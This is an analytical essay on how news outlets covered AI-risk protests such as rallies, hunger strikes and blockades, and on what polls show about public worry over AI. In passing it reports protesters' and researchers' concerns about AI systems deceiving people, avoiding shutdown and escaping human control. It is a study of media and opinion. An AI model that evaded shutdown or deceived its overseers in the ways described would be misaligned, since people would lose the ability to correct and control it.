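Ozden is right that comparing two articles hides the advantage of greater reach. But greater reach only helps if the average reader ends up more favourable to the cause than someone who read nothing. If the articles make readers slightly less favourable, a larger audience increases the harm. Joly's and Nylund's experiments cannot test this because all their participants read about some kind of protest. Vandeweerdt's study and the trial with 100 articles can, because both included a group that read no article. Their results are fairly encouraging for protesters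 who want attention for an issue, but less so for those who want a particular policy.

Faunalytics' *Extreme And Effective Aren't The Same* adds that laboratory experiments leave out what happens around a protest, such as a violent state response, which might turn opinion in the protesters' favour. Such experiments also rarely follow participants for long enough to see whether people forget the activists and remember the issue, or the other way round.

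### Does it help if people already know the cause?

Nylund thinks that climate change may be so widely recognised as urgent that support for action survives dislike of the activists. The Stanford article makes the related point that a single protest is unlikely to change anyone's mind about a cause that people have long debated in moral terms. Both explanations are plausible, because someone who has heard about climate change for twenty years already knows about it from droughts, scientists and election campaigns, and one more disruptive protest adds little to that.

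Someone who has never thought about AI escaping human control may have little to judge the danger by except the activists warning about it. Protest should therefore have a stronger effect when the issue is unfamiliar, whether it persuades people or puts them off. This is a prediction, because none of these experiments compared a well-known cause with an obscure one.

Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because Americans knew Trump extremely well and extreme protest still moved their opinions. Whether people accept that a problem exists may matter more than whether they have heard of it. Joly and colleagues cite an American experiment by Dylan Bugden in which peaceful protest and civil disobedience increased support for the climate movement, but only among Democrats and independents who accepted that humans were causing climate change. The other participants had presumably heard of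 climate change too.

Being well known can also count against activists. In Joly's experiment, 23 per cent of those who read about the protest in the park later said that the activists had blocked the street, apparently because German news had so often shown people glued to roads. AI protesters have less of a reputation, and their tactics may still shape it. Joly and colleagues describe one laboratory study in which people thought better of rebel groups after reading that they used demonstrations or hunger strikes, while blockades and sit-ins had no significant effect. Foreign rebel groups are a distant comparison, but the result suggests that different disruptive tactics may leave different impressions.

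A researcher could test whether familiarity matters by explaining to half the participants how people could lose control of AI, a week before everyone reads about either a march or a blockade. If the blockade reduced belief in the danger only among people who had not had the explanation, that would show that prior knowledge prevents disruptive protest from weakening this belief.

Prior knowledge also helps readers fill in what a news story leaves out. Davis notes that the *Daily Mail*'s report on the two activists who threw soup at Van Gogh's *Sunflowers* did not mention their demand. Most British readers could still have guessed that it concerned oil and the climate. If a report on a blockade outside an AI company left out the reason, many readers would be unable to guess it.

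## What has news about AI risk protests stressed?

Several news articles about AI risk protests explain what the protesters are afraid of, although the headlines have focused on arrests, T-shirts and "doom prophets". Besides loss of control, reporters have written about military contracts, pensions and water, usually because the protesters brought those subjects up.

These impressions come from about two dozen hand-picked news items, so they can't support percentages. No systematic content analysis of AI protest news has been found, but there is research on AI news in general. *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, by Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, examines who gets to speak in that news and how they frame AI. The subtitle of *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) refers to a "cautionary bias" in North American stories. If North American news already tends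 to warn about AI, a protest story has to include a good deal about the danger just to match other coverage.

The closest comparable study of protest coverage, *From disruptive protests to disrupted news frames* (2025), uses 6,632 articles to compare how 21 German news sources framed disruptive and conventional climate protests. A similar study of AI protests would avoid the main weakness of a hand-picked set of articles, which is that odd headlines are easier to notice than dull ones.

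### The Pentagon protest of 2024

On 12 February 2024 dozens of people protested outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters as employees were going home. PauseAI had organised the protest with another group, No AGI. No AGI opposes building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that could do any intellectual task a person can. A month earlier OpenAI had deleted a ban on military uses from its usage policy, and reports followed within days that it was taking on the Pentagon as a client.

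Much of the coverage was about the military. PauseAI's press page lists the headlines "AI protest at OpenAI HQ in San Francisco focuses on military work" and "Stop working with Pentagon: OpenAI staff face protests". Longterm Wiki's copy of the protest announcement links the first headline to Bloomberg.

The organisers themselves had chosen the theme that the press stressed. Lead organiser Holly Elmore of PauseAI US explained in *Holly Elmore's Shortform*, a forum post written the next day, that PauseAI's protests have a "big ask", which is always to pause AI, and a "small ask", which is usually tied to the news and goes into the press release. The group had planned a general protest against OpenAI before the Pentagon story broke, then made the story its small ask. Elmore believed that most onlookers would only ever learn the big ask, but people who saw only the Bloomberg headline learned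 the small one.

The small request also caused a dispute about accuracy. Elmore's press release at first confused OpenAI's usage policy with its charter, a much more important document. She corrected the mistake, but one person who attended still accused her of misleading people. The Pentagon work concerned cybersecurity, according to The Decoder's *Pause AI and No AGI activists protest against AGI outside OpenAI office*, though many readers would imagine something more warlike.

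Not every outlet made the military the main subject. The Decoder reported that the protesters' main concern was AGI, and VentureBeat's *Protesters gather outside OpenAI office opposing military AI and AGI* gave the two subjects equal weight. But VentureBeat's article did not make loss of control salient, because it did not explain how AI might escape control and reported two other worries instead. The founder of No AGI told the site that people would lose meaning from their lives if AGI did everything for them, and Elmore complained that OpenAI kept going back on its promises.

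### The hunger strikes of September 2025

On 1 September 2025, StopAI co-founder Guido Reichstadter set up a folding chair and a sign outside Anthropic's office and stopped eating, taking only electrolytes and vitamins. Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, began a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's office in London. He wanted Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, to say that the company would stop releasing frontier models if the other leading developers did too.

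Some headlines highlighted the strikers' own message. Business Insider's *The threat of 'superhuman' AI has sparked hunger strikes* (2025) made the danger the grammatical subject. The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025) put the call for an end to AI in its headline and opened with three men worried about the threat AI could pose to human existence. Business Insider also published *I'm on a hunger strike outside DeepMind's office in London* (Trazzi, 2025), an essay based on an interview with one of the men. He described what he feared most about AI, including that the newest models were close to having dangerous capabilities.

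The Telegraph ran a less kind headline, "Anti-AI Doom Prophets Launch Hunger Strike Outside Google", quoted in ArnoldIT's *Hey, No Gain without Pain. Very Googley* (2025). But the reporter, Matthew Field, also wrote that Hassabis and other technology leaders had themselves warned of risks to mankind, and that some people feared a runaway superintelligence might choose to eliminate humanity. His article described the danger more fully than VentureBeat's, which had a neutral headline. The phrase "doom prophets" is also hard to code, because it ridicules the protesters while telling readers that they are predicting doom.

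UnHerd's *What the tech giants aren't telling us* (2025) also combined ridicule with discussion of danger. The columnist joked that one of the London hunger strikers, who was posting about the fast from day one, had only missed breakfast at that point. The columnist used the jokes to lead into the protesters' belief that superintelligent AI threatens all life on Earth, which appeared below a photo captioned with the question of whether people are underreacting to the risks. It's hard to know whether readers remembered the joke about breakfast or the warning about superintelligence.

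Trazzi thinks the strike was worthwhile. *The hunger strike to stop the AI race*, the post releasing his 22-minute documentary about it, mentions coverage by The Verge, the Telegraph and Sky News and support from employees inside DeepMind. Employee support may matter a lot for changing a company, but it doesn't show what the public learned. The post also lists the Telegraph's coverage as a success without distinguishing the headline from the text.

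A hunger strike lasts long enough for reporters to ask about AI and to become curious about the striker. A writer for UnHerd later went hiking with Reichstadter in the Berkeley Hills for a profile. It covered his climate activism and a two-week hunger strike in 2022, and included a photograph of him chained to a fence during an abortion-rights protest. These details make him more interesting, but they also make it easier to see AI as the latest in a series of causes.

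### Marches and a walkout in 2026

There were no arrests for reporters to lead with at Stop the AI Race's march in March 2026. Futurism quoted an organiser's argument that the heads of AI companies also say the risk is real, and described the fear as AI breaking out of containment. It also reported Trazzi's claim that the march was the biggest AI safety protest in US history.

In July, the emphasis shifted to crowd size and location. *Photos* (Hunter, 2026), a picture story for Mission Local, had a headline about hundreds protesting at the offices of OpenAI and Anthropic, and a summary line with the route. Neither mentioned why people were protesting. Photo galleries probably cover most peaceful marches this way, including marches about other issues, such as rents.

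Two days after Mission Local's gallery, a website about global warming published Worrall's (2026) *The ship may have sailed on nonviolence*, which invited readers to "Meet the Human Extinction Radicals Fighting the Rise of Artificial Intelligence". The phrase could be read as saying that the radicals favour extinction. The post's summary line, "Climate activism is so 2025", treats AI risk as this year's fashion in protest.

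The conservative blog HotAir covered the September march similarly. Its headline was about T-shirts and marching robots, and its summary line called the protest small and mentioned the "custom tees" and robots before the demand for emergency action.

Both posts mention the danger, or at least the protesters' belief in it, but they use it as another sign that the protesters are odd. Of the three routes described earlier, this is association, since the danger and the eccentricity appear in the same sentence. It is evidence of a link only in the news. Readers of either site may already have held the same view.

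Coverage of the 20 October walkout had the opposite problem, in that it was respectful but stressed dangers other than loss of control. KQED counted about two dozen people outside OpenAI's San Francisco office and quoted two of their signs, "We Didn't Elect Big Tech" and another about water and data centres. The organisers at Irreplaceable had said they wanted to "give voice to anxiety and anger about AI", which is broad enough to include nearly any complaint. An organiser from Stop the AI Race also spoke, so people worried about loss of control were there. But they shared the event with people who had other worries, and a reporter would have been wrong to write only about loss of control.

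### Two blockades on one day

Two protests on 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic went public, offer an unusually good comparison because both groups used the same tactic. One group blocked the doors of Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco, and the other rushed to block the entrance of Nasdaq's building in Times Square, New York. Police arrested about four people in each city.

Wilkins (2026) put the New York arrests in the headline, *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic's IPO*, as Pho and KQED did with those in San Francisco.

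Below their headlines, the articles described different dangers. Pho's subheading was about Anthropic's own warnings of catastrophic risk, so even someone who read only the top of the page would have seen the danger. The article then explained that recursive self-improvement could speed up progress towards an uncontrollable superintelligence. KQED's second paragraph mentioned fears that AI companies were using models they couldn't control to do their research. It also named Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September and accused AI leaders of "gambling with our lives".

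In Wilkins's Futurism article, the New York protest was about money, war and surveillance. The group Stop Funding Billionaires argued that pension funds would end up holding Anthropic's shares and that teachers and firefighters would lose their savings when the AI bubble burst. An arrested protester accused AI companies of profiting from atrocities by the US military and "stealing water for data centers". The article doesn't mention AI escaping human control, yet KQED's summary line described the protests in both cities as "over AI risk".

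The arrests took most of the headlines, but the protesters' own messages shaped much of the text below them. The two sets of articles differed in how much they said about the danger, so blockades don't simply drive it out of the news. The comparison is imperfect because different outlets covered the two events and Wilkins has an obvious interest in the economics of AI. KQED also found people at the San Francisco protest who were worried about a bubble, so the protesters there didn't all share the same concern. Still, the protesters' message seems to have affected which danger the articles described, and their tactic seems to have affected how visible it was.

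Arrests also produce further stories. Police told Pho that the four people arrested at Anthropic would get court dates. KQED's earlier article *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial* reported that police had arrested Reichstadter outside OpenAI for allegedly breaking a court order barring him from the premises. He and other StopAI members were then awaiting trial over earlier protests. The previous month, a member of their defence team had handed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, a subpoena on stage at a theatre, which made national headlines.

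The new events in KQED's story were an arrest, a court order and a trial, though KQED also stated in its opening sentence that the group was trying to prevent AI from ending humanity. Each further arrest gives reporters more legal history to summarise, which takes up space in the story whether or not anyone is hostile to the cause.

### The hunger strike of November 2026

On 23 November Elliot Callender, 22, began posting daily updates from a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. He had listed eight conditions and promised to stop if any one was met. Anthropic could meet one on its own, by putting a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on all its products.

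That demand seems well suited to headlines. It is short and alarming, and it asks the company to restate a risk it had already described to investors. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) quoted the warning in its headline. Wes Davis's *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI* (Gizmodo, 2026) and Ferreira's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) paraphrased the danger in theirs. Ferreira's full headline also mentioned recursive self-improvement and Callender's plan to move on to OpenAI.

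TechSpot and Gizmodo both explained a fair amount about the risks. TechSpot said that each improved version of an AI system could become better at making the next, and that acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown might be useful to AI systems with very different goals, which researchers call instrumental convergence. Gizmodo used that term but explained it as AI accomplishing its goals in unanticipated ways, which is a different concern. A coder who recorded only whether each article explained a danger would count both, even though Gizmodo's explanation was wrong.

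Technical demands carry this risk. A photograph from day eight shows a sign urging Anthropic to stop doing "really stupid idea", a pun on the initials of recursive self-improvement that only people who already know the initials would understand.

Callender would also stop if someone produced a credible new framework for how agents make decisions, or if civil infrastructure collapsed for more than 72 hours. TechSpot listed these unusual conditions without much mockery, and called the infrastructure condition "pretty sensible", along with his plan to stop if his health got too bad. A less friendly writer could easily have focused the whole story on the unusual conditions.

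### Does a hunger strike get more on the danger than a blockade?

The table compares twelve of the items. Its fifth column gives some of the people or documents that each one quoted or cited.

| News item | Tactic | Subject of headline | What readers learn about danger | Sources include | Said of protesters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VentureBeat, February 2024 | Rally | Opposition to military AI and AGI | AGI could take meaning from people's lives | Both organisers | Dozens, urging staff to quit |
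| Business Insider, September 2025 | Hunger strike | Threat of "superhuman" AI | Frontier AI as a threat | Trazzi | Want company leaders to agree to a pause |
| The San Francisco Standard, September 2025 | Hunger strike | Call to end AI | Threat to human existence | Two strikers | Three men with "deep concerns" |
| The Telegraph, quoted by ArnoldIT, 2025 | Hunger strike | Protesters | Runaway superintelligence | Technology leaders' warnings | "Doom prophets" |
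| UnHerd column, September 2025 | Hunger strike | Technology companies | Superintelligence could kill everyone | Strikers' statement | One mocked for early tweeting |
| KQED, earlier OpenAI protest | Protest, allegedly against a court order | Arrest and trial | AI could end humanity | Jail records | Awaiting trial |
| KQED, October 2026 | Walkout | Call to freeze AI | Corporate power, water use | Irreplaceable | About two dozen |
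| Pho, November 2026 | Blockade | Arrests | Self-improvement, uncontrollable AI | Police, Anthropic's filing | Handcuffs, rain gear |
| KQED, November 2026 | Blockade | Arrests | Models that companies can't control | Anthropic's website | Included a former Anthropic researcher |
| Wilkins, November 2026 | Blockade | Arrests | Pension losses, war, surveillance | Activists | Rushed to block the door |
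| TechSpot, November 2026 | Hunger strike | Strike and proposed warning | Self-improvement, avoiding shutdown | Callender, Anthropic | Could fast for 40 days |
| Wes Davis, November 2026 | Hunger strike | Strike against self-improving AI | Self-improvement | Callender, Anthropic's filing | Shared a table with empty plates |

Hunger strikes did better than blockades in the headlines, probably because very little happens at a hunger strike. A reporter who wants to say something new about a man sitting on a chair and not eating has to write about why he is doing it. At a blockade, the arrests can fill the headline on their own. Of the four protest frames described earlier, a blockade fits "riot" or "confrontation" almost automatically, while a hunger strike leaves reporters to choose between "spectacle" and "debate".

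The articles differ less than their headlines do. Pho's account of the San Francisco blockade explained self-improvement about as well as TechSpot's account of the hunger strike did. So the advantage of a hunger strike may be mostly with people who read only headlines. That still matters a lot, since most people who see a headline probably don't open the article.

Even that advantage is uncertain. Local newsrooms supplied most of the San Francisco blockade coverage here, and technology sites supplied most of the coverage of Callender's strike, so the difference could come from the outlets. The same Mission Local reporter wrote an article on each event. By its tenth day, the hunger strike had led to a feature about the AI safety movement's tactics, *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026). Pho asked in the headline whether the movement was ready for "drastic measures", and the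 summary line was about the gap between activists' urgency and their willingness to act on it. In that one pair of articles, the subheading about catastrophic risk appeared in the article on the blockade.

The three technology sites also didn't choose their coverage independently. Gizmodo credited Tom's Hardware with spotting the strike. On 27 November, Tom's Hardware and TechSpot both reported that the strike was in its third day, but by Callender's own count it was in its fifth, which suggests that they were relying on the same older information. The sites' similar headlines are therefore weaker evidence about hunger strikes than three independent reports would be.

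### Who explains the danger?

The protest paradigm predicts that reporters will rely on officials, whose account usually makes protesters look worse. AI protests are unusual because their targets partly agree with them. Field cited Hassabis, Pho cited Anthropic's share filing, and TechSpot noted that the "AI might kill everyone" warning wasn't far from what the company had told investors. Wes Davis added that Anthropic had reported in its filing that a threshold calling for precautions against self-improvement had been crossed.

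AI companies' own warnings about the technology give activists an advantage that few other movements have. Journalists who don't trust a hunger striker can attribute the same warning to a company worth a trillion dollars, even if the company doesn't comment on the protest. Business Insider and Gizmodo both asked Anthropic about the hunger strikes and got no immediate reply, but they could still quote the company's earlier statements.

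The advantage is limited because a company can admit a danger and still present itself as the right one to handle it. Anthropic's statement, quoted by KQED, that self-improvement could "come sooner than most institutions are prepared for" supports the protesters' fear but not their proposed ban.

Outlets used this material differently. Among these items, local newsrooms reported arrests, crowd sizes and streets first, and mentioned the danger a line or two later. Technology sites gave more space to the protesters' demands, perhaps because their readers already follow AI and would be less interested in a basic report of a sit-in. National outlets varied most, from Business Insider's headline about the threat of AI to the Telegraph's about doom prophets. Partisan sites used the boldest labels. These differences don't support a ranking of outlets, because a sympathetic editor at the Telegraph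 could have reversed its place in the comparison by changing only the headline on Field's article.

### Violence and the groups' responsibility

Violence needs separate treatment because neither a blockade nor a hunger strike involves it. In November 2025, OpenAI told employees at its headquarters to shelter in place. Callers to the police that day alleged that a co-founder of StopAI had threatened to go to several of the company's San Francisco offices and murder people. An attack took place at Sam Altman's home about five months later.

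Coverage then turned to the protest groups. The headline of Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) called them the anti-AI groups "facing questions" after the attack. This mentions the two groups and the attack together, though facing questions isn't evidence of involvement. Wasow found that violent protest by a movement led to headlines about riots. Here the groups became the subject of coverage even though the events were an alleged threat by one person and an attack on one man's home.

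There is a reasonable case for asking the questions. A group that tells the public an AI company may kill everyone can't choose who hears it, and a listener might conclude that violence is self-defence. The groups also had a shared history, since both of StopAI's founders had been involved in PauseAI and one had led No AGI, PauseAI's partner in the 2024 protest.

Elmore told Fortune that StopAI's founders wanted civil disobedience that broke the law and PauseAI did not, so "I kicked them out". Another person told Fortune that all the groups trying to raise awareness of AI's dangers were easy to conflate.

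After the alarm at OpenAI, PauseAI US said in a statement in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices* that it vets the signs at its protests and rejects any with words or images, such as blood, that might suggest violence. The group said it also bans figurative language that could sound like a threat and has a volunteer make sure that protesters don't obstruct the pavement. It acknowledged working with the StopAI co-founder on a protest in 2024 but said that it was the main organiser and had kept to its own standards.

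These replies answer criticism of the groups' conduct well. PauseAI had split from the founders over lawbreaking much milder than violence, so it is hard to hold the group responsible for an alleged threat by one of them. The replies are less effective in defending the groups' message, because no rule about signs can control what a stranger concludes from the claim that AI might kill everyone. But if making that claim is irresponsible in itself, the AI companies that have warned of extinction are open to the same criticism.

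Answering such questions has a downside even for a group with good answers, because an article about which group expelled whom, and what its volunteers do about pavements, is about protesters rather than AI risk. PauseAI US could persuade readers that it is peaceful without telling them how AI might escape human control. The subject was still in the news three months after the attack, when Worrall's headline about "Human Extinction Radicals" opened with a quotation about nonviolence.

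## Which AI dangers does the public think about, and what put them there?

By late September 2026, nearly three in four Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Far fewer seem to have been thinking about that danger before a pollster mentioned it. When people described their worries in their own words, they had more often talked about lost skills, lost jobs and false information. It is unclear how much protest contributed to the concern about survival, because protests, warnings from inside AI companies and reports of rogue AI agents came close together that month.

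### What people are worried about when asked

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll from 30 September, found that 38 per cent of adults were very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. When they had to choose, 52 per cent worried more about people using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent more about autonomous AI agents. A third of adults is still a large audience for groups whose main fear is AI that acts on its own.

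Most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), but they wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it. In Quinnipiac's poll, too, more respondents wanted US companies to slow down (47 per cent) than to halt powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated (30 per cent). The second option is close to what PauseAI wants.

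The Associated Press and the research centre NORC surveyed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many wanted it to protect workers. But "human control" is vague. Someone who favours it may be picturing a doctor who checks an AI's diagnosis rather than a system that resists being switched off.

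Concern about AI ending humanity has also become more partisan. In 2023, 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned, compared with 61 and 44 per cent by September 2026, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a similar split for 18 to 21 September, when 53 per cent of Democrats, 45 per cent of Independents and 29 per cent of Republicans called AI's risks very serious.

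### Endorsing a worry and having it in mind

Second-level agenda-setting is about the worries people have in mind, meaning those they bring up without a reminder, rather than those they endorse when a pollster mentions them. A person can sincerely express concern about extinction in a survey and then not think about it again for months.

Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was losing jobs, including his own. He could picture this happening on a road he knows, with self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate all day and night. He also raised the danger of robots killing people, but described it by referring to the film *Terminator*.

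*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June. Twenty-seven per cent thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent put AI among their top two issues. In Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), people who rated AI's risks to society as high explained why in their own words. Far fewer people raise the danger when the question does less to suggest it.

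| Question | Poll | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Are you concerned that AI could threaten human survival? | Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Is AI likely to make humanity extinct? | Jain, May–June 2026 | 27% likely |
| Why do you rate AI's risks as high? (open question) | Pew Research Center, 2025 | 17% of those who did so mentioned control of AI, or about 10% of all adults |
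| What are your two top issues? | Jain, May–June 2026 | 6% chose AI, for any reason |

Some of the drop has nothing to do with salience, because being concerned about a possibility is different from thinking it likely, and the polls had different samples and dates. But Jain's last figure is striking on its own. It shows that 25 per cent of voters thought extinction likely and left AI out of their top two issues, so only about 2 per cent thought it likely and included AI. Roughly 7 per cent of those who expected extinction therefore ranked AI as a top issue, compared with 5 or 6 per cent of everyone else. Rounding makes these figures approximate, but believing that AI will probably kill everyone seems to have made people hardly more likely to prioritise it. About two-thirds of the voters who ranked AI highly did not think extinction was likely, so they presumably had some other attribute of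 AI in mind.

Voters can fear extinction from AI and still put the price of food first, especially if no politician seems likely to do anything about AI, so a low ranking doesn't mean they don't care. About four in ten Americans in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party on the subject. AI did not top voters' priorities even after the September warnings. In *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, Saad (2026) reports that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war led the list before the November elections.

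Jain argued that the danger stays theoretical for voters as long as they see no effect on their own lives. A colleague, Kobe Yank-Jacobs, feared that only a crisis would make AI more salient, but protesters are trying to make it more salient without one.

A sceptic might doubt that people hold these beliefs. One commenter on the forum post *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it* argued that people will always answer polls on subjects they know nothing about, but that their answers are easily swayed and don't lead to action. Another largely agreed, but thought the answers showed how concerned people would be if AI became more salient.

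The first commenter is probably right about action but too dismissive about belief. In 2023 YouGov reworded its question so that it no longer assumed AI could end humanity, and stopped asking beforehand about a pause and "profound risks". The results were almost identical, with 18 per cent very concerned and 28 per cent somewhat concerned. If people had made up their answers, those changes should have affected the results more. In the same research, though, AI ranked only fifth among nine possible causes of extinction.

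### In their own words

In Pew's survey, the 57 per cent of adults who rated AI's risks as high most often (27 per cent) said that AI erodes human abilities and connections, for example by making people lazy. False or unreliable information was mentioned by 18 per cent, people's ability to control AI by 17 per cent, and crime and other malicious uses by 11 per cent. The control category covers more than AI escaping, since the man Pew quotes to illustrate it thought society would be too slow to regulate the technology. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) similarly found that Americans who thought AI unsafe mainly blamed inaccurate information, malicious use, and too little control and regulation.

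In February 2026 Change Research asked 1,741 voters how they expected AI to change things over the next five years (*Americans Feel AI’s Impact and Worry About the Future*, 2026). About one in five of those who answered raised job loss or the concentration of wealth. Misinformation came second and declining skills third. Dozens of people, disproportionately younger women, mentioned water, energy and data centres. Loss of control was not among the themes.

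Jobs led that survey but were not among the four reasons Pew described. Pew's question about risks to society may lead people to think about character and truth, while one about the next five years leads them to think about work. The five-year limit also makes extinction a less likely answer, since many people would expect it later, if at all. Opinion may also have changed, because AI-related layoffs had been in the news by February. Gallup (2026) found that 79 per cent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over ten years, up from 73 per cent in 2025.

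These three open-ended surveys took place before September 2026, so they are a useful baseline but can't show whether the autumn's alarm moved loss of control up the public's list of AI dangers.

### Is AI risk still an unfamiliar cause?

Disruptive protest may help or harm an unfamiliar cause more than a well-known one. By late 2026, AI risk was only partly unfamiliar, since most people had heard the warnings but many did not know the reasons for them.

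In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 76 per cent of adults surveyed in June and July had heard, read or seen at least a moderate amount about AI, and only 5 per cent had come across nothing. But among people who hadn't used AI in the past month, 47 per cent had heard little or nothing, so a protest story could still be an early introduction to the subject for some of them.

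The public knows less about the technical danger. Future of Life Institute (2025), a survey by an organisation that campaigns on AI risk, found that just under half of American adults could accurately assess AI's ability to deceive people, and even fewer could assess its ability to avoid being shut down. Both abilities are central to the argument that AI could escape human control. People with higher knowledge scores were also more likely to see the risks as good reasons not to develop very advanced AI, though the survey can't show that learning about AI made them more worried.

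Voters also know some AI companies better than others. In Change Research's survey, 63 per cent of voters had never heard of Anthropic, while 46 per cent had an unfavourable view of OpenAI. A headline about arrests at Anthropic's offices would have meant little to most voters in February, though the company must have become better known by its share sale in November.

Need for orientation should therefore be fairly high, since people who are worried about AI but don't understand how it could escape control have reason to look for guidance. The theory predicts that news, including protest news, has more influence on *how* they think AI is dangerous than on whether they think so. They have probably heard the warning that AI might kill everyone, so a protester who explains deception or shutdown would be telling them something new rather than repeating it.

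This prediction depends on people finding the danger relevant, and Jain's results suggest that many don't. Someone who endorses the worry but ranks AI below everything else may not look for an explanation.

Annenberg's results on data centres show how quickly opinion can change on a danger that feels closer. Opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49 per cent in February and March to 61 per cent in June and July. Most respondents took part in both waves, so a change in who answered can't explain the rise. The share who expected AI's overall impact on the country to be negative did not change significantly over the same months, so people had become much more troubled by one attribute of AI without changing their general view of it.

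### Which dangers the news stresses

Until at least late 2024, news about AI's harms rarely mentioned catastrophe. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) analysed 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries, covering January 2022 to October 2024, that each mentioned at least one harm. The researchers used GPT-4o to summarise and categorise the harms.

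Societal risks, such as job losses and political deception, appeared in 50.6 per cent of the articles. Legal risks, such as privacy violations and discrimination, appeared in 32.9 per cent, and cognitive risks, which include over-reliance on AI and lost creativity, in 14.2 per cent. Existential risks appeared in 7.2 per cent and environmental risks in 1.9 per cent.

These figures are approximate. GPT-4o often disagreed with the human coders about the category, so the researchers kept only the six categories in which it found at least 70 per cent of the cases the humans found. Paywalls also kept many articles out of the sample.

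The choice of categories also affects the results. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), by the same researchers, applied a different scheme to 12,385 articles from six countries. In American news, 37.3 per cent of articles covered socioeconomic and environmental harms, 31.1 per cent malicious use, and 20 per cent AI safety, failures and limitations. Within the last category, left-leaning outlets wrote about unreliable systems, such as chatbots with crude guardrails, while right-leaning ones concentrated on extinction and loss of control. The share of articles about losing control was therefore smaller than 20 per cent.

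Pew's open answers match this coverage only loosely. People mentioned the erosion of human abilities more than anything else, while cognitive risks came a distant third in the news. People may mention this erosion so often because they can see it for themselves. One of Pew's respondents was a teacher worried about how children would learn to think. Control of AI was also more prominent in people's answers than existential risk was in the articles. The comparison is rough, because Pew asked for one main reason while an article could contain several harms, but it gives little support to the idea that the public simply copied its list from the news.

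The partisan pattern is also hard to explain by news coverage alone. In the 27-country sample, existential risks appeared in 9.1 per cent of articles from right-leaning outlets and 6.8 per cent of those from left-leaning ones. If readers had adopted what their own side's outlets stressed, conservatives should have become more worried about extinction than liberals, but the opposite happened. Coverage may have changed after October 2024. Political leaders may also have influenced opinion, since President Trump has opposed slowing AI development and many conservatives may have followed him.

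### Do warnings of extinction crowd out other dangers?

Critics of AI risk campaigns often argue that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, that May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

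Hoes and Gilardi showed participants five headlines with short introductory texts, or none at all. One group's headlines were about AI as an existential threat, another's about immediate risks and a third's about benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ between groups in content but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In later studies, participants also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

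The existential headlines modestly raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, and in the first study ratings of AI's capability to cause those harms rose by 0.18.

The second study came closest to finding a distraction effect. Participants who saw existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.051). The larger third study found no such drop. Throughout, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the potential impact of the two kinds of harm about equally, which is odd if they took extinction literally.

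These results are good evidence that people can become more worried about one danger without becoming less worried about another. They are weaker evidence against displacement in the agenda-setting sense, because the experiments measured ratings. A participant can rate every danger a ten but can name only a few in answer to an open question, so extinction could still have made jobs less likely to come to mind.

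The article examines only whether existential headlines reduce concern about immediate harms. Activists who fear loss of control have the opposite problem, that attention to water, pensions and jobs might reduce concern about the danger they fear.

Hoes and Gilardi varied which danger the headlines stressed, but not who was warning of it or how. Those differences may matter to someone reading about a blockade, so the experiments did not test the effect of protest. They suggest what could happen if protest coverage conveyed the danger clearly, but not whether it does.

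### What happened in September 2026?

Several possible sources of alarm coincided in September. Leaders of AI companies called for a slowdown, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, there were reports of rogue AI agents, and protesters marched. Newsrooms mostly attributed the alarm to the industry's warnings. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) said its poll results came "in the wake of warnings from industry figures". *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) presented a Politico poll as a sign that most Americans believed AI leaders' warnings. Quinnipiac's release began with the warnings about rogue agents, and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* began with "a series of warnings" that week.

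These guesses are reasonable, but they rest on timing, and the protests happened at much the same time. Distrust is another difficulty for the industry explanation, since 74 per cent of Americans in Quinnipiac's poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. People may still believe leaders they distrust when those leaders admit something that seems to go against their own interests.

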